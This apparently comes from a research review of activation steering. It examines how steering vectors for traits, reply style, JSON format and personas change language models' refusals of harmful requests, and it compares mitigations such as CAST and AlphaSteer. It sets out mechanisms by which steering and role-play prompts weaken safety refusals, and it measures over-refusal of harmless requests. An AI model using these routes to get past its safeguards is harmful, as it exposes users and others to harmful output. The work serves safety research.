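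A link between warnings and refusal could still have two explanations. The warning direction might contain part of the model's harm judgment, or it might affect the refusal decision after that judgment. Researchers could help distinguish these by removing the warning vector's component along the harmfulness direction and steering again. If the altered vector still changed warnings but no longer changed refusals, developers might be able to reduce warnings without weakening refusal, provided they left the harm signal intact.

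## Steering evidence on trait and style vectors

Researchers have counted models' refusals while steering personality-like traits, reply length and output format, but not yet while steering caveats. If refusal were fully separable from the rest of a model's behaviour, steering any of these would leave refusal rates unchanged.

### Nine traits in six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose nine traits with no deliberate link to refusal, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user), openness, self-awareness and a preference for immediate reward. They computed each trait's vector by giving the model multiple-choice questions, paired with either the answer that shows the trait or the opposite answer, and averaging the difference in activations at the answer letter.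 They then added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 while the model answered 100 harmful requests, both as written and in two adversarial formats, and a judge model scored the replies.

On the plain requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. In the adversarial formats, it often changed compliance by more than 30 points, with changes ranging from −50 to +57. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

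A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of whether steering towards it would raise or lower harmful compliance. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, perhaps because the refusal direction partly tracks harm and hostile answers register as harmful.

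A vector's cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted the line

change in harmful compliance per unit of steering = γ₀ + γ₁·cos(v, r)

where v is the trait vector and r is the refusal direction. Vectors that pointed against r tended to raise harmful compliance, and vectors that pointed along it tended to lower it. The table shows the share of the variance that the cosine explained.

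| Model | Plain requests | First adversarial format | Second adversarial format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first adversarial format, in which the cosine explains at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, is a weak counterexample because steering changed its harmful compliance by only 1.4 points on average in that format, which left little variance to explain.

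Over-refusal also varied with a vector's cosine with r. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points against r, reduced refusals of harmless requests, while the anti-LGBTQ vector, which points along r, sharply increased them. This suggests that the vectors change a model's general readiness to refuse rather than its ability to recognise harm.

The fit is impressive, but each line has only nine points, one per trait, and nobody tested it on new traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* did test on held-out behaviours and found that cosines predicted little. A strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is still a good reason to distrust a vector.

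### Why removing the refusal direction is not enough

If overlap with the refusal direction r causes the change in harmful compliance, removing the overlap should prevent it. Li and colleagues replaced each trait vector v with v − (v·r)r before adding it to the activations. This reduced the average size of the change by 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-14B in the first adversarial format, for example, the average size fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

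The cosine can predict nearly all of the variation between traits even if the overlap causes only a fifth of the effect. Suppose every trait vector has x units along r and 4x units along a second direction that affects refusal just as strongly. The total effect is proportional to 5x, so x predicts it perfectly. Removing the part along r still leaves 4x, or 80% of the effect.

Li and colleagues' first explanation is that refusal depends on several directions, as in the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, so a vector orthogonal to r may still overlap with the others. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports this view. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, even five-dimensional steering subspaces did not capture all of refusal in general contexts.

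Their second explanation is that later layers recreate the refusal component the researcher removed. Wollschläger and colleagues traced a similar indirect effect between orthogonal directions. Measuring the refusal signal in later layers after adding the altered vector would help show how much this effect contributes.

### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering), leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the steering vector:

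v* = v − (v·q)q, rescaled to the length of v

Here q is a unit vector that the method learns by solving

minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_over-refusal ≤ ε₂

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words on harmful requests. L_effect measures how much the model's predictions with v* differ from those with v on prompts that bring out the trait. L_over-refusal measures how much steering raises the probability of refusal words on harmless requests that sound harmful. Li and Kasneci set ε₂ to zero, so steering with v* should not increase over-refusal.

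To measure refusal, they collected a small set R of tokens that are common in each model's own refusals, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "illegal" for Qwen. If p(t) is the probability of token t without steering and s(t) is its probability with steering, the safety loss averages

D = Σ p(t) log[p(t) / s(t)] for t in R

over the first four tokens of the unsteered reply. The over-refusal loss uses the same formula with p and s swapped. L_effect covers the whole vocabulary and the first 16 tokens, because a trait may take longer to appear than a refusal.

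Training combines the three losses into

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_over-refusal − ε₂)

After each step, the weight λ on a constraint rises if v* violates the constraint and falls, to a minimum of zero, if v* satisfies it. This balances the losses automatically, so the researcher only has to set the tolerances.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows average harmful compliance across these traits and seven kinds of prompt, one plain and six adversarial. Three of the adversarial kinds were not in CAST's training data.

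| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the usual refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

CAST removed nearly all of the increase in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The improvement also held on the adversarial prompts, which were not used in training.

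The CAST vectors also largely preserved the traits. A judge model rated how strongly replies showed each trait, and Li and Kasneci divided the change in rating caused by the CAST vector by the change caused by the original vector. This preservation ratio averaged 104.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, 112.6% in Llama and 87.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. On XSTest, over-refusal was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

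Li and Kasneci report that CAST vectors never raised harmful compliance by more than five points, but this holds only after averaging over the three traits. At a strength of 1.5, Llama's CAST vector for corrigibility raised it by 12.5 points on one kind of adversarial prompt, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

### Is there a separable harmful component?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage to safety comes from a component of the vector that contributes little to the trait. Their best evidence comes from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-14B, tested with a very tight limit on L_effect. The original vector raised harmful compliance by 9.9 points, whereas the CAST vector lowered it by 2.7 points and kept 93% of the effect on the trait.

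CAST can reverse a vector's effect on refusal as well as remove it. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector controls a trait and the second controls refusal, and take v = (1, −0.5), which strengthens the trait and weakens refusal. Removing the component along q = (0.447, −0.894) leaves (0.6, 0.3), and rescaling to the original length gives (1, 0.5). The trait is as strong as before, but the vector now strengthens refusal.

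In any number of dimensions, the right q can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees from it. CAST is therefore a search for a new steering vector over half of all possible directions. Its success shows that researchers can often produce a trait without losing refusals, but not that the original vector consists of a trait part and a harmful part.

It also does not show that the harmful part has only one dimension. Li and Kasneci compared removing one, two, four and eight directions from Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector. Removing one direction preserved the trait best, with a change of +1.11 in its rating, compared with +0.49 for two directions and about +0.95 for four or eight. They take this as evidence that one direction is enough.

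But removing several directions from a single vector is always equivalent to removing one suitably chosen direction. If p is the part of v in the removed subspace, then removing the component of v along p / ‖p‖ subtracts p. Any result obtained with eight directions could therefore have been obtained with one, so the differences can come only from how well each search went.

The directions that CAST learned for different traits overlapped to varying degrees, with pairwise cosines of 0.24–0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that was not used to learn them. The vector's effect on harmful compliance fell from +10.6 to +4.7 points, whereas removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself lowered it to −5.5. So the traits share part of what affects compliance, but no single direction accounts for all of it.

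Rescaling could explain some of the preservation ratios above 100%. If q has a cosine of 0.5 with v, removing q from v leaves 87% of v's original length, and restoring that length makes the remainder about 15% larger. Li and Kasneci suggest instead that the trait and the harmful component partly compete.

The CAST vectors also affect refusal, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 24.5% to 15.7%. The safety loss encourages this because D becomes negative when steering makes refusal words more likely. For example, if steering raises a single token's probability from p = 0.8 to s = 0.9, D is about −0.09. Training therefore keeps strengthening refusal as long as the two constraints allow.

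In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the CAST vectors at a strength of 1 lowered harmful compliance by about 9 points on average, and subtracting them lowered it by about 15. If refusal changed in proportion to steering strength, subtracting the vectors would have raised compliance. Training both added and subtracted the vectors, so it favoured ones that strengthen refusal either way.

Li and Kasneci then dropped the constraints one at a time for Llama's corrigibility vector. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model, with the trait rated from 0 to 10.

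| Version | Harmful compliance | Trait rating | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Full CAST | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| No limit on over-refusal | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| No limit on loss of the trait | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither limit | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Without either limit, the model refused so many harmless requests that it rarely showed the trait. If the harmful component were cleanly separate, removing it would have restored refusal without these side effects, even with no limits. Li and Kasneci call the harmful component separable but "tightly entangled" with the parts of the space that encode the trait and appropriate refusals.

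The power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-14B shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Most of the harmful compliance that steering added could be removed with little loss of the trait. Loosening the limit on L_effect lowered compliance by only another 1.3 points, further below the unsteered level, but cut the trait's effect from +1.52 to +0.65.

CAST's main weakness for studying tone is that it defines refusal by its usual words. If a vector for casual speech changes "I cannot help with that" to "Nope, count me out", the model still refuses, but "cannot" becomes less likely. The safety loss therefore rises, and training pushes the model back towards its formal wording. The reported drops in harmful compliance do not have this problem, because a judge model scored whole replies. Applying CAST to tone would require a training loss that also counts refusals in the new tone.

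### Sycophancy, conciseness and JSON

Most of these vectors represent attitudes rather than ways of writing. In an appendix, Li and Kasneci test three more vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, including one for conciseness. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, with harmful compliance averaged over the same seven kinds of prompt.

| Vector | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, CAST | Intended effect, original | Intended effect, CAST |
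|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +10.6 points | −5.5 points | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Preference for immediate reward | +4.2 points | −12.0 points | +1.10 | +1.44 |
| Conciseness (negative means shorter) | +8.0 points | −12.3 points | −10.7 | −10.9 |

The sycophancy vector raised harmful compliance considerably but barely made the model more sycophantic, so a vector can affect refusal without producing the behaviour it is named after. The result is poor evidence that CAST preserves sycophancy, because the vector added almost none.

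Conciseness is the closest of the three to style, and the original vector weakened refusal while shortening replies. The effect depended heavily on the prompt. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose by only 2.2 points from a baseline of 2.4%, while the change across the six kinds of adversarial prompt ranged from −20.9 to +26.1 points. CAST still shortened replies but left compliance with plain harmful requests within 0.2 points of the baseline. This is encouraging for developers who want shorter replies, but the result comes from one model.

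In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a steering vector for JSON output. They computed it from 400 requests by averaging the difference in activations at the last input token with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Steering with this vector raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6–13 points in three older chat models. It also raised Llama-2-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, and with one kind of adversarial prompt from 77% to 89%.

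A vector designed to make models more willing to answer harmless requests weakened safety more than the JSON vector did, raising Llama-3-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising because, unlike the JSON vector, it was meant to reduce refusals.

The simplest explanation is that the format displaces the usual opening of a refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where a JSON reply has a bracket instead of "I cannot". After a bracket, the model tends to continue with an answer. Epifantsev and colleagues found a similar effect when they required a single-letter answer. Asking for JSON in the prompt, without steering, would show whether the format alone is enough.

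Xiong and colleagues also propose that steering makes the model's representations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one late layer, 58.2% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line after JSON steering. This is weak evidence because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The share was similar with the compliance vector, 60.8%, even though that vector weakened refusal more.

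Influence also runs from refusal to other behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models and measured the side effects with

entanglement = √[average of (steered score − unsteered score)²]

taken over all the tests that the steering did not target. Every method had substantial side effects. Suppressing refusal changed scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in some models and to the right in others.

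### Reducing over-refusal without weakening refusal

A developer may want to change only a model's mistaken refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. They then checked whether the models stayed fluent, kept their general knowledge, and still refused harmful requests, both plain and adversarial.

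One of their five methods tries to separate the two kinds of refusal geometrically. It estimates a false-refusal vector f from harmless requests that sound harmful and a true-refusal vector t from harmful requests, each contrasted with ordinary harmless ones. It then uses

f − λ(t·f)t

where t has length 1 and λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. The table compares this method with an ordinary difference in means whose training examples included refusals of harmful requests. Safety is based on Llama Guard 2's ratings of the replies, and all changes are in percentage points.

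| Model | Method | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap removed | +9 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in means | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Overlap removed | +7 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference in means | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap removed | +28 | +1 | −9 |
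| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | +18 | +4 | −16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Overlap removed | +9 | +4 | −10 |

The models mostly kept their general abilities, and on plain harmful requests the two kinds of refusal looked fairly separable. On adversarial requests, all five methods reduced safety in all four models, by 5 to 30 points. Removing the overlap with true refusal led to smaller losses than using the difference in means, but did not prevent them. Leaving refusals of harmful requests out of the training examples gave similar results, so including them offered little protection.

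Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial versions of harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore has the same effect on the adversarial ones. Goyal and Daumé also chose each method's settings by its results on ordinary prompts, so the procedure did nothing to preserve refusal of adversarial prompts.

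Li and colleagues' trait vectors also caused small changes on plain requests and much larger ones on adversarial requests. A developer who tests a new style vector only on plain harmful requests could easily conclude wrongly that it leaves refusal intact.

### Steering only the harmful requests

An ordinary steering vector is the same for every request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the added vector depend on the activation:

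h becomes h + a·Mh

where a is the steering strength and M is a learned matrix. They want Mh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector d for harmful ones.

To achieve the first aim, Sheng and colleagues collect the activations of many harmless requests as the columns of a matrix H. They use "null space of H" to mean the set of directions at right angles to every column. If P projects onto this space, then PH = 0, so any matrix M = NP gives MH = NPH = 0. Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so they treat the harmless activations as exactly zero in the directions where they are weakest. They then choose N by regularised least squares so that M maps the activations of harmful requests as close to d as possible.

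For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, for topic, tone and harm, and the harm coordinate is zero for every harmless request. P then keeps only the harm coordinate. A harmless request gets no steering, regardless of its topic or tone, while a request with a harm value of 1 gets the full refusal vector.

The next table compares AlphaSteer with adding the refusal vector to every request. Harmful compliance is the average over seven kinds of adversarial prompt, and the harmless requests come from XSTest.

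| Model | Steering | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.0% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector on every request | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector on every request | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75.3% | 82.0% |
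| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal vector on every request | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 1.8% | 79.2% |

AlphaSteer achieved most of the safety gain of the plain refusal vector while barely increasing over-refusal. Scores on mathematics and general instructions also stayed within a few points of the unsteered models. The activations for adversarial requests must therefore still differ from those for harmless requests in directions where the harmless activations have little component, even though the two groups looked close together in Goyal and Daumé's two-dimensional plots.

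Sheng and colleagues separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not refusal from tone, but their algebra also applies to style vectors. If H includes harmless requests in both a casual and a formal tone, a developer can compute a style vector v as the difference between the mean activations for the two tones. Then v is a combination of the columns of H, so Mv is close to zero. When v is added to a harmful request's activation h, M(h + v) ≈ Mh ≈ d, so the push towards refusal is about the same as it would be without v.

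The guarantee doesn't cover a tone that is missing from H. The matrix might push harmless requests in that tone towards refusal, or a style vector for it might cancel part of the refusal vector on harmful requests. The argument also covers only the steered layer, so an experiment would have to test whether the refusals survive in the finished reply. Sheng and colleagues note that they don't know how well the method works on larger models or reasoning models.

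## Steering evidence on personas

A persona combines a tone with a disposition, meaning what the character is inclined to do. A company building a product on a model might write a system prompt that makes the model a sarcastic bartender or a patient tutor. Sarcasm and patience are partly matters of tone, but they also suggest what a character would agree to do. If tone is separable from the decision to refuse, the bartender and the tutor should refuse the same requests. Steering experiments can test this by changing the persona inside the model and counting refusals, but most of them change tone and disposition together.

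### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the extraction of a direction from a short description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the steps. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The target model answers questions under both prompts, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each reply. The persona vector v is the mean activation for replies that show the trait minus the mean for replies that suppress it.

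The researcher computes the steering vector v at every layer and keeps the one that steers best. For the trait "evil", a steering strength of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, while 1.5 makes it suggest manipulation and harmful actions. This result doesn't show that style affects decisions, because willingness to do harm is part of the trait.

The projection of the last prompt token's activation onto v also predicts, before the model replies, how strongly the reply will show the trait. An operator with access to activations could therefore check whether a system prompt meant to make the model playful also raises sycophancy. A low projection would not establish that refusal is intact, because a persona can affect refusal without expressing the measured trait.

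Chen and Arditi also recommend adding a persona vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait. Earlier tests of this method measured only general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured refusal in models fine-tuned on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. At the highest strength, the hallucination vector cut harmful compliance on HarmBench from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the models still scored at least 70% of the maximum for hallucination. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between benchmarks.

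Steering may have produced the hallucination result by preventing damage from the training data. Without steering, Llama's harmful compliance was 61% after training on the hallucination data but 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once and did not try a random vector, so some of the effect might not be specific to hallucination. Their result concerns changes to the weights, which an operator who only writes prompts doesn't make.

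### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over each role's replies into one vector, then used PCA to find how the roles differed most. In all three models, the main component had fantastical characters such as bards at one end and analysts and reviewers at the other, and the model's default character lay close to the analysts' end.

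The assistant axis approximates this component with the difference in means between default replies and replies fully in a role. The axis includes manner as well as identity. Steering far away from the default often made the models write mystical, theatrical prose. The traits least similar to Llama's default character included "sarcastic", "irreverent" and "flippant", which are tones an operator might request.

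Lu and colleagues tested the effect on safety with 1,100 pairs of a harmful character and a related question. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received the question alone. Steering towards the default character greatly reduced harmful answers but only slightly increased refusals, and only in some models. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when a user asked a model playing a violent environmental extremist how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

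Counting refusals would not have shown most of this improvement. It would also not show when a persona makes a model's answers more harmful without changing whether it answers. Operators testing a new persona should therefore measure harmful answers as well as refusals.

In another experiment, Qwen 3 32B answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The further its first reply lay from the default end of the axis, the more often it answered the request harmfully, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52. Position on the axis therefore explains about 15–27% of the variation. Harmful answers rarely followed replies near the default end. The kind of character also mattered. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

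A user can also move the model along the axis without assigning it a role. Requests for a particular writing voice, such as rougher and more ironic prose, pushed activations away from the default, as did emotional disclosures. Coding and practical how-to questions kept them near it. The style results suggest that asking for a different style can shift the same signal as asking for a different character. But Lu and colleagues did not test whether an ironic voice by itself increases harmful answers, and the correlation across roles can't show whether it does, because the roles differ in morals as well as tone.

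Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the projection onto the axis, where v is the axis scaled to length 1:

h becomes h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

If τ is 2 and h·v is −1, the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 2. If h·v is already above 2, nothing changes. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. In one conversation, Qwen still played an insider-trading broker under capping but redirected or refused the unethical requests. An operator would want this outcome, but a single conversation doesn't show how much of a character's voice usually survives.

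### A compliant persona and refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, by Zhong and Li, steers a persona against refusal, using a "compliant" persona direction extracted from last-prompt-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 20, this direction's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Both directions were also close to orthogonal to the assistant axis, with cosines between −0.12 and 0.13.

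Adding the persona vector at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Qwen's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li conclude that persona and refusal are separate directions that interact, as in the toy example where a later layer subtracts persona from harm.

Persona steering could cancel refusal directly despite the small cosines. In Llama, steering three units along the persona direction moves the activation by −0.54 units along the refusal direction (3 × −0.18). Whether that is enough to cancel refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction. A better test would remove the refusal component from the persona vector before steering, as Li and colleagues did with their trait vectors.

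It is also unclear whether the compliant persona is a persona. Its positive instructions tell the model to give complete, direct answers without hedging, while its negative instructions tell it to refuse, deflect or bury the answer in caveats. Some extraction questions include the line "No warnings or caveats please, just the facts." The resulting direction combines willingness to answer with a blunt style. Because refusal is part of the contrast, steering along this direction very likely affects refusal.

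The compliant persona direction may be another refusal direction with its sign reversed, despite its small cosine with the usual refusal direction. The usual direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, while the persona direction contrasts two sets of instructions about how to answer. Two directions can both involve refusing and still be nearly orthogonal. Joad and colleagues, for example, found a cosine of only about 0.10 between the usual refusal direction and one that contrasted harmless requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered.

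Zhong and Li also steered eight other traits, including hostility, patience and diplomacy, and found that opposite traits had roughly opposite effects on hostility and emotional attunement. They take this as evidence that persona directions encode dispositions instead of surface style. But a judge can infer hostility from tone alone, so the scores can't distinguish disposition from style. Zhong and Li did not count refusals under these traits, although steering patience or hostility would have come closer to testing style than steering compliance.

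Steering cut Llama's refusal rate to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its replies were flagged as harmful by at least one of two classifiers. Another 56.2% contained no listed refusal phrase and were not flagged. Zhong and Li call these replies degenerate and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, which would make the intervention look more like damage than a change of persona.

However, the "degenerate" category holds every reply that doesn't fit another category. It covers 25.9% of Qwen's replies without any steering, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to be incoherent that often. Steered answers to 50 harmless questions were all coherent. The category could include harmless redirections, like those on the assistant axis, and refusals in words that the phrase list doesn't contain. A blunt persona would make such refusals more likely, so the true refusal rate could be well above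 1.6%.

### Does the persona act late?

Zhong and Li divide refusal into three stages. The model detects harm, combines the evidence along the refusal direction, and expresses the refusal in late layers. They argue that the persona acts at the last stage, so the model still computes a refusal but doesn't express it. To test this, they added the persona vector at layer 20 and then either ablated the persona direction or added the refusal direction at various layers. In the table, "harmful" means at least one classifier flagged the reply.

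| Change made in addition to persona steering | Llama refused | Llama harmful | Qwen refused | Qwen harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 42.2% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| Persona ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Persona ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 6.4% |
| Persona ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 75.7% | 12.8% |
| Persona ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 27.8% |
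| Random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 32.3% | 30.4% |
| Refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 23.0% | 66.1% |
| Refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 69.6% | 16.9% |

Zhong and Li emphasise that ablation at layer 20 restores refusal almost completely. But they add the vector at that same layer, so the ablation removes it immediately and mostly undoes the steering. Ablation at layer 18 happens before the vector is added, so its failure to restore refusal doesn't help locate the effect either.

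The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. In Llama, ablating the persona direction at layer 22 undid 88% of the drop in refusal, but ablating it at layer 24 undid only 50%. In Qwen, ablation more than undid the drop at layer 22 and undid 17% at layer 24. So the persona's effect still depended on the persona direction two layers after steering, but by layer 24 much of it had moved into other directions. This is good evidence that layers in this range convert the persona signal into a change in refusal.

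The results of adding the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding it at layer 14 did not bring back refusal phrases, while adding it at layer 22 partly did, which is consistent with a late effect. But the early addition also produced strange replies. Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, yet a judge that rated leaked harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the unsteered model. These can't be ordinary harmful answers, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure.

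Zhong and Li added the persona vector only at layer 20, so they could not have observed an effect in earlier layers. Their experiment shows that a late change is enough to suppress refusal, even after the earlier layers have processed the request normally. A system prompt, by contrast, can influence activations from the first layers onward, including those that represent harm. Adding the vector at several earlier layers and measuring the harm signal each time would better test where personas usually act.

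Evidence from role-play prompts partly supports the idea that harm recognition survives when refusal weakens. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found that these prompts cut refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. Where refusal disappeared, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed close to its usual form at the request (similarity 0.75–0.80) but much less so at the start of the reply (0.09–0.14). The loss therefore appears at a later token position, not necessarily at a later layer. If this pattern also holds for ordinary personas, an operator could monitor the model's recognition of harm at the user's request even when the persona has weakened refusal.

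### The character of the user

An earlier study, *Who's Asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), changed the model's impression of the user instead of the model's own character. It built vectors for traits such as altruism and selfishness from yes-or-no questions, then added or subtracted them in Llama 2 13B. Without steering, the model answered 39% of 100 indirectly worded harmful requests. Subtracting the "selfish user" vector raised this to 52%, while steering refusal directly, by subtracting a refusal vector, raised it only to 42%.

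The comparison depends on a weak refusal vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues derived it from questions about whether the model saw fit to respond. Arditi and colleagues instead derived a direction from harmful and harmless requests, and used it to remove nearly all refusal phrases from Llama-3 8B's responses. The gap between the two interventions is also only about ten requests.

The "selfish user" and refusal vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.88, but one raised the response rate about four times as much as the other. Some of this similarity probably comes from the format, because vectors built from "Yes" answers resembled one another whatever their meaning. A high cosine similarity can therefore be as misleading as a low one about how vectors affect behaviour.

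Their explanation also differs from Zhong and Li's. Steering worked best at layer 13 of 40, and when Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the model describe its altered activations in words, it gave more innocent motives for the same requests. In their account, persona changes how the model interprets a request, before it decides whether to refuse. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different characters (the user's and the model's), in different models and at different depths.

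Prompts did not reproduce the steering results. Describing the user as altruistic or law-abiding mostly did not make the model more willing to answer, and only "curious" raised the response rate significantly. Prompted personas of both kinds also led to refusals of harmless requests. An operator who describes its users as trustworthy professionals can't assume the description will have the same effect as a "trustworthy user" vector.

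### Personas assigned by prompt

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and steering directly. They defined 25 personas by five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They gave each persona to four models through either a system prompt of about 50 words or steering vectors. The table shows average harmful compliance across the personas on about 380 requests.

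| Model | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Steering was much more dangerous than prompting in Llama and much less dangerous in the other models. The ranking of personas by harmfulness could also change between the two methods. When the methods were matched for how strongly the persona showed on harmless prompts, Llama with a highly conscientious and agreeable persona gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time under prompting and 81.8% under steering. Llama's conscientiousness vector pointed against its refusal direction, which may explain part of this reversal.

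Steering also produced quite different activations from prompting in the layers most relevant to safety (cosines of 0.11–0.20), whereas a system prompt and a prompt with example conversations produced activations similar to each other (0.83–0.92). Zhong and Li's result for a steered persona is therefore weak evidence about a prompted one, especially in another model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that even the sign of the cosine between a role-play direction and refusal depended on the model's architecture.

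Prompted personas had more consistent effects across models. Their danger rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.71–0.96, and low conscientiousness led to harmful compliance rates of 35–47% in all four models. An operator can therefore learn something from tests of the same prompt on other models. But *Persona Non Grata* uses extreme personalities, including narcissists and psychopaths, so its averages overstate the risk of an ordinary brand voice. A careless character also differs from a careful one in its attitude to rules, so the result doesn't show that a casual tone is dangerous.

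*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models assigned a persona initially answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without one. Over a long conversation, their refusal rate on harmful requests moved towards that of the models without a persona, so a test limited to the first reply could overstate a persona's lasting effect on harmful requests.

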